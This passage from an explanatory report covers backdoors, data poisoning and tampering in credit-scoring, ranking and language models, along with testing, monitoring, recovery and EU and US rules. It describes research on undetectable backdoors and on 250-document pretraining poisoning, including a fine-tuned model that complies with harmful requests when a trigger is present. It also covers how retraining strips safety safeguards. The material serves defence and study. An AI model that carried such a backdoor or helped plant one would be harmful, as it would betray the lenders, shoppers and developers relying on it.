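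None of these white-box proofs covers the tree ensembles that many banks use. Nobody can hide a backdoor in a small enough model, either. The invented lender's model consists of three numbers and a threshold, so anyone can read it and see what it does. This is a good reason to buy a simple model when it predicts almost as well as a complicated one.

### Why a clean test result proves so little

An accuracy test can miss a well-made backdoor because it uses ordinary applications, which almost never trigger one. A robustness test can also miss it, even though it searches for small changes that reverse a decision, because the tester doesn't have the key that triggers the backdoor.

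Goldwasser and colleagues show that weak search is not the only obstacle to verifying a model's robustness. In a perfectly robust model, no small change to an input can reverse the answer. If a vendor can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that guarantees such a model, the backdoored model's answer to any input can be reversed by a small change, yet no efficient test can tell it from the honest model. An efficient test that accepts the honest model will therefore almost always accept the backdoored one, and a test strict enough to reject both doesn't help the buyer choose.

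Robustness tests are still worth running because they can find weaknesses that ordinary applicants or fraudsters might discover for themselves. Such weaknesses are probably a more common problem than a malicious vendor.

Repeating the training can also miss a backdoor. If the vendor planted it through the random numbers used in training, an auditor who reuses the vendor's random seed will reproduce the backdoor and find a perfect match. The buyer therefore has to choose the seed, or several parties have to generate it together so that none of them controls it. Even then, the check works only if the buyer has specified the training procedure and is paying mainly for computing power, because a bank that is paying for expertise has no procedure of its own to check against.

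A buyer can't count on further training to remove the backdoor. A vendor can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The rewritten network is so redundant that changing any single parameter doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its individual effect, so it makes no adjustments. A buyer who noticed that training changed nothing would have reason to be suspicious, but most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive further training. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can be made to survive it.

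Another repair scores several copies of each application, each with random noise added, and averages the scores. This blocks a backdoor triggered by changes much smaller than the noise. But a vendor who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the lender can't keep increasing the noise without making its scores useless.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

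Two of the same researchers later helped develop a defence that doesn't depend on detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The buyer asks the model about random other cases and uses those answers to work out the one it needs, without ever asking about that case directly.

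Suppose the invented lender has bought a model that is meant to compute its score, *z* = −3 + 0.8 × (late payments) + 4 × (debt ÷ income). The model does so for nearly everyone, but the vendor has rigged it to give one favoured applicant, who has one late payment and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.45, a score of −2 instead of −0.4. That would lower the applicant's estimated chance of default from 40% to 12%.

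The lender asks about two made-up applicants instead.

| Applicant | Late payments | Debt ÷ income | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First made-up applicant | 3 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| Second made-up applicant | 5 | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| Favoured applicant, worked out from the other two | 1 | 0.45 | −0.4 |

The three applicants are equally spaced on a straight line, so the favoured applicant's score has to be 2.0 − (4.4 − 2.0), or −0.4. The vendor can't prepare false answers for the made-up applicants because it doesn't know which ones the lender will choose, and making the model wrong about many applicants would show up in an accuracy test. The lender repeats the process with other random pairs and takes the median, in case a few answers are false. Adding noise to the application is weaker because the model then scores only close neighbours of the favoured applicant, and the vendor can corrupt all of those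 scores.

The method needs no past loans, and the number of questions doesn't rise with the number of features. But it magnifies ordinary errors. It guarantees an answer within *δ* of the right one only if the model is already within *δ* ÷ (20*n*) for most applicants, where *n* is the number of features. With two features, an error of 0.01 can become 0.4. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the magnification for a case with harmless random noise, and stop the vendor from pushing an applicant's expected score up or down.

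They prove similar results for two other kinds of relationship. One is a polynomial of degree *d*, for which the magnification is on the order of (*n* × *d*²)^*d* with *n* features. For ten features and degree two, that is 1,600 before a constant factor.

The other covers many rules based on yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. The buyer queries the suspect model to find out which combinations of features matter, then uses its own data to estimate the weight of each. The vendor has almost no influence on the resulting model.

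All these methods depend on conditions that credit data don't meet. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range, whereas real incomes and debts cluster. They also require the true outcomes to follow the assumed pattern very closely. For decision trees that test up to five of 32 yes-or-no features, the theorem requires both the best such tree and the suspect model to be wrong in no more than about one case in 37,000, which is more accurate than any lender can be in predicting defaults.

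Even where the conditions for a linear score hold, a lender with a few hundred past loans could usually fit its own model instead of using the vendor's. So the work proves that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected, but it is not yet a practical tool for banks.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no query-based method for removing backdoors can always be much more efficient than training a new model. If the true answers have no pattern, the answer in one case gives no information about any other, so querying the suspect model is no better than collecting the same amount of fresh data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved a similar limit in 2024 for defenders who can read the parameters.

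### Two hundred and fifty documents

A vendor may also sell a backdoored model without knowing it. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages during pretraining, and anyone can publish a web page. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, which would be impractical for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, hiding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained a short piece of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

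The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A trigger phrase that appears only in the false data is like a product with no genuine ratings, because there are no genuine data to counteract the false data. This may explain part of the result, along with larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples.

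The pattern also held for other tasks. In one, a model switched from English to German after the trigger. In another, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learnt to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined how well the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

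Making a model write gibberish is much simpler than making it favour one brand. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, or whether the backdoors survive the full training that a commercial model gets after pretraining. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text. They also placed the documents in the training data themselves, so they didn't show that an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters.

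Follow-up work has started to fill these gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces text that outsiders add to other people's web pages as it passes through crawling, extraction and filtering. Earlier work had concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that planted text can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. It also notes that earlier pretraining studies tested only what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does.

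*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a result for particular models and a simple task, not as a constant.

### Scoring with a bought-in language model

A shop that ranks products with a third-party language model also gets any backdoors the model picked up in training. None of these studies shows that planted web pages have changed a credit score or a product ranking, but none tested a ranking model and found it safe either.

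The backdoor the team tested most thoroughly would be fairly easy to contain. If a listing included the trigger, the model would return gibberish instead of a ranking, so the shop could reject any answer that isn't a valid list of products and fall back on keyword search. A backdoor that raised one product by three places would be much harder to notice.

Fine-tuning is probably the easier target, because sellers write much of the text that a shop would use for it. If the shop tolerates a fixed share of bad examples, attackers can add more of them as the dataset grows. A 0.1% limit allows 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. The shop should instead limit the absolute number of bad examples, and count near-identical examples from connected sellers together.

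Rewriting listings in neutral language before the model reads them would remove many triggers, but not one based on a genuine product name. The shop could also compare the rankings with those of a model from another company. If the rankings agreed, that would be only weak reassurance, since both companies may have trained their models on the same poisoned pages.

### Training a model to resist its holder

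Anyone who holds a model's parameters can change its behaviour by training it further. Developers of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, worry that people will retrain them to remove safeguards against dangerous requests. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. The developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the parameters until those attempts fail.

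The protection often failed when other people tested it, despite good early results. In 2024 Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two prominent methods and found that ordinary variations in the further training, such as a different random seed or data order, could undo them. The original tests, like early tests of data filters, had apparently covered too few kinds of attack.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers may not need to train a model further to get around its safeguards. If a safeguard suppresses harmful knowledge but leaves it in the model, simpler methods can still bring it out. The paper proposes an extra training stage that makes both kinds of attack less successful, but presents it only as a first step.

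Defences are difficult to compare because researchers test them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, and tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

Leaving the knowledge out of the pretraining data seems to work better. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from that data, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had. The models could still use the information if somebody supplied it in the prompt.

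These repeated failures are a good reason not to rely on tamper-resistant training, but nobody has shown that every such method must fail. The 2022 theorems, by contrast, rule out every efficient test for certain backdoors.

Tamper-resistant training cannot stop someone who can write to the parameter file from replacing the whole file with another model. At best, it can make altering a model as much work as training a new one. That might be a serious obstacle with a large language model, but the invented lender's weights take a few seconds to replace. An owner can also change the decisions without touching the parameters. For most credit scores and product rankings, detecting changes therefore makes more sense than training the model to resist them, although an owner with physical access can defeat the trusted hardware that would report them.

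A buyer could reduce the number of people who can tamper with a model by leaving the parameters with the vendor and sending it applications to score. The buyer's staff then couldn't retrain the model or edit its weights. But the buyer would have only black-box access, and by the signature theorem, a dishonest vendor can hide a backdoor in any classifier from someone with only that access. A buyer that takes the parameters can inspect them, choose a simpler model or train its own, but then has to guard against tampering by its own employees.

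## Testing, monitoring and recovering from an attack

Whether a company buys its model or trains its own, it needs to test whether its defences work together. The most direct way is to pay people to attack the system. Some real attacks will still get through, so the company also needs to be able to notice them and undo the damage.

### A test that a buyer could demand

The test needs the same four parts as a threat model, with the budget set in money. A budget of $2,000 lets testers buy whatever does the most damage, such as fake reviews, hidden text in a listing or forged payslips, whereas a limit of 200 fake accounts would restrict them to one kind of attack. The prices should be realistic. In He and colleagues' example, a fake review of a $25 product cost the seller about $19.40, so $2,000 would buy roughly 100.

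The testers should know exactly how the defences work, because filters that stop familiar attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Someone outside the shop should pick the target items at random and include some with few ratings. The testers should attack a copy of the live system, and the shop should use its signed manifest to show that the copy matches. Paying testers extra for each success also helps, because any defence can look good if testers don't try hard. A second team can start with an ordinary employee's login instead of a customer account.

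In a hypothetical result for the kettle shop, each target item starts in the top ten results for 2% of relevant searches. Each additional percentage point brings its seller 40 more sales, at a profit of $6 each.

| Attack budget | Searches with the target in the first ten | Extra profit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3% | $240 | −$260 |
| $2,000 | 9% | $1,680 | −$320 |
| $10,000 | 52% | $12,000 | $2,000 |

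A shop can be safe from a seller who will spend up to $2,000 but not from one who will spend $10,000, so the most useful number to report is the smallest budget at which an attack is profitable. Rankings also change without an attack, so testers should take the change in the attacked product's ranking and subtract the average change for similar products that nobody attacked.

A lender should count wrong approvals, wrong refusals and the money involved. If one attack gets 50 bad loans of $2,000 approved and another gets five of $40,000, the second causes a tenth as many wrong decisions but puts twice as much money at risk.

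Both companies should then measure accuracy for honest users with the defences on and off, because a shop could score very well on target-item exposure simply by hiding every new kettle. They should report results for new sellers, new customers and people with unusual tastes separately, because the defences are most likely to harm those groups.

The number of attempts matters too. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

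### Why average accuracy hides a targeted attack

An attack on a few cases lowers average accuracy by

share of cases attacked × (normal accuracy − accuracy on those cases).

If a model is right 90% of the time and an attacker makes it wrong in all of the 0.1% of cases that matter to them, average accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000), or 0.3 points, so the fall would be indistinguishable from sampling error. The company would need about 440,000 cases for the fall to be twice the standard error.

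The test data may be poisoned along with the training data. If a shop sets aside a random tenth of last month's ratings for testing, some of them come from the attacker's fake accounts, and predicting those ratings correctly raises the model's score. A poisoned model can therefore score better than a clean one. The shop should use test ratings from customers it has verified and break the results down by item and seller.

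### Watching the live system

Planted test accounts are run by the shop itself and have histories that never change. If one kettle is suddenly recommended to 30 out of 100 such accounts, something in the model or its other data has changed. The shop has to keep these accounts out of the training data. They won't reveal an attack that affects only customers unlike them, such as people who have just bought a particular caliper.

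A lender can do the same with a fixed set of invented applications. Their scores should stay exactly the same between approved changes, so the test gives the lender another check on insiders, in addition to comparing live parameters with approved ones.

A comparison model is a copy of the live model trained without the last 30 days of data. If an item ranks high in the live model but low in the comparison model, its high rank depends on recent data. That is normal for a new kettle but suspicious for a kettle that has been on sale for ten years.

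Comparing predictions with outcomes is the hardest check for an attacker to evade. Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 10%, and 200 of them came through one broker. The lender expects about 20 of those 200 to default, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2. If 38 default, the excess is more than four standard deviations. Across all 10,000 loans, the same 18 extra defaults would be well within one standard deviation. However, outcomes take months to arrive, and the lender never sees them for applicants it refused. To find wrong refusals, it has to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally turn down.

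### An alarm, a false alarm and a missed attack

In an invented example, three sellers each appear in the first ten results about 1,000 times a day, with a standard deviation of 50. The shop raises an alarm when a seller's daily count exceeds its average over the previous 28 days by more than 200.

| | Sudden fake campaign | Television appearance | Slow fake campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances today | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
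| Average of previous 28 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,371 |
| Excess | 400 | 600 | 29 |
| Alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count in the comparison model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,340 |
| Share of purchases returned | 19% | 4% | 19% |

The sudden campaign sets off the alarm on its first day. The seller whose kettle was on television also sets it off, and the comparison model can't show that this seller's popularity is genuine, because genuine popularity can be as recent as fake popularity. Staff have to check other evidence, such as whether the buyers' accounts share payment cards. The seller's return rate later shows that the sales were genuine, since 4% is normal for this shop.

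The slow campaign raises the daily number of appearances by only two each day for 200 days. The 28-day average rises too, so the excess over that average never gets far above 29, and the chance that random variation sets off the alarm at any point is only about 7%. The comparison model also misses the campaign because it is trained on most of the false data.

Lowering the limit from 200 to 150 wouldn't help much. With 10,000 honest sellers, it would raise false alarms from one every two or three days to about 16 a day. A running total works better. Each day the shop adds that day's count minus 1,025, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. An alarm set at a total of 500 catches the slow campaign after about 35 days, when the gain is still only 70 appearances a day. But because the 1,025 is fixed, any honest seller whose business grows steadily will set off the alarm too.

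### Undoing the damage

The shop should first freeze updates, so that the model keeps running but stops learning. It should also save a copy of the current model and its logs, which it will need as evidence. Freezing fails if the ranking still uses live sales counts, because fake purchases will continue to change it. A rival who can set off alarms at will can also exploit freezing to keep the shop's model out of date.

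The next step is to restore a trusted version from before the attack. If the shop discovers the slow campaign on day 200 and keeps 90 days of old versions, its oldest is from day 110, when the campaign had already gained 220 appearances. Restoring that version would remove less than half of the 400. Keeping a few much older versions, perhaps one per quarter, would cost little and protect against this. Those versions won't cover newer products, and their code may contain security flaws that the shop has since fixed, so staff should restore only the old parameters and keep the current code.

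Staff then use the records behind each rating to trace the suspect data, starting with the accounts that rated the promoted kettle. This will miss some fake accounts and flag some genuine customers. The shop also has to find everything it produced from the bad ratings, such as product averages and generated descriptions, because deleting a row from the rating matrix leaves those unchanged.

Retraining on the remaining data can restore part of the attack's effect, because real customers clicked on the kettle and bought it while it was near the top of the list. The shop can give less weight to clicks on the kettle from the weeks of the attack. Before the new model goes live, the testers should repeat the successful attack on it, because the same seller could otherwise use that attack again.

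Compensation is the last step and probably the hardest to get right. The shop can rerun old searches through the clean model to see which kettles would have appeared. If the attack took 400 sales at $6 from 12 rivals, they lost an average of $200 each, but nobody can say which rival a particular customer would have chosen. A lender can rescore everyone it refused while the model was compromised and invite those who now pass to apply again, though some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Two Sigma could repay its clients because it could tell from its trading records which funds had lost money, but few shops keep comparable records.

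### Removing data without full retraining

Retraining a large model can take weeks, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model forget particular data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the data into parts, called shards, and training one model on each. To forget a user, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained that user's data. On a dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything. RecEraser (2022) adapts the method to recommendation models by putting similar users in the same shard, so that each model can still learn from the similarities between them.

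Sharding suits one customer who wants to leave better than it suits an attack. If *k* fake accounts fall at random into *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*).

With 20 shards, five fake accounts affect 4.5 shards on average, but 200 affect practically all 20, so sharding no longer reduces the retraining needed. Sorting accounts into shards by sign-up date would help against attackers who opened their accounts within one week, but not against those who opened them gradually.

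Faster methods adjust the trained parameters directly, such as by using the influence formula to estimate the effect of the fake ratings and subtract it. In the example of the film that ten genuine users gave 2 stars and ten fake accounts gave 5 stars, all with *p* = 1, the model predicts 3.5 stars. Retraining without the fake ratings would lower that to 2. The formula estimates the correction as 10 × (5 − 3.5) ÷ 20, or 0.75, which lowers the prediction only to 2.75 and leaves half of the attack's effect in place.

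Experiments on larger models also give little reason for confidence in unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested a range of unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they didn't reliably remove the poison's effects, even with a generous computing budget. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) examined what happens when the defender has found only some of the bad data. Most methods failed unless nearly all of it had been found. So did full retraining, because the model learns the attack again from whatever bad data is left. Neither study tested recommendation models, but a shop that is able to retrain should do so, and should put most of its effort into tracing the bad data.

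### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers most of these attacks by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they perform. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial inputs. Systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article doesn't specify how large an attack a system must withstand or what test result counts as a pass. Its cybersecurity duty also does little about insiders, because an owner or an employee with write access would not normally count as an unauthorised third party.

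Credit scoring counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives as one example a system that turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a number to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The invented lender's model fits that description well. Systems that only monitor loans after the bank has made them are outside the category. William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains that systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud are also outside it, so Article 15 won't apply to many of the fraud detectors that criminals attack every day. A shop's product ranking isn't on the high-risk list either.

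The rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force a week earlier postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay include late preparation of technical standards. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, which matters a lot to a lender that retrains every month.

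A buyer can choose which attacks to test from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers poisoning, altered inputs and instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. It also provides a shared vocabulary and surveys defences, but it isn't a test that a model can pass or fail.

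### US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model after launch, and checking vendor models even when their code is secret. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The people who processed Two Sigma's tickets lacked both.

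The guidance is about models that turn out to be wrong, but a bank that followed it would also catch some attacks, such as the broker's bad loans. It doesn't recommend attacking the model to test it. It isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticize banks merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The regulators plan to ask banks how they use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

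### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most direct rules on manipulated recommendations, for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the text from the Council of the EU, these platforms must assess every year how intentional manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation", affects the serious risks they pose to society. A campaign to promote a single product would probably be too small to count as such a risk. Possible remedies include testing and adapting their recommendation models. The platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

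The audit doesn't have to include an attack, or even an experiment on the recommendation model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary. An auditor who wants to test has rights that include access to the platform's data, staff and testing environments, and the platform may not interfere with the choice of samples.

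In the second round of audits, in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). Failing a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative, so these totals are almost useless for judging whether anyone can manipulate the rankings.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first round of audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and finds inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors borrowed their approach from financial auditing, which checks that a control exists and works at one moment, but a recommendation model changes all the time. Relying on a platform's own explanations is also risky. In an earlier study cited in the paper, researchers ran TikTok accounts that had never posted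 a comment. For 34% of the videos those accounts saw, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run simulated users and record what the platform shows them, like the planted accounts described above. The platform chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who found a problem this way might not be hired again. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on matters the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).
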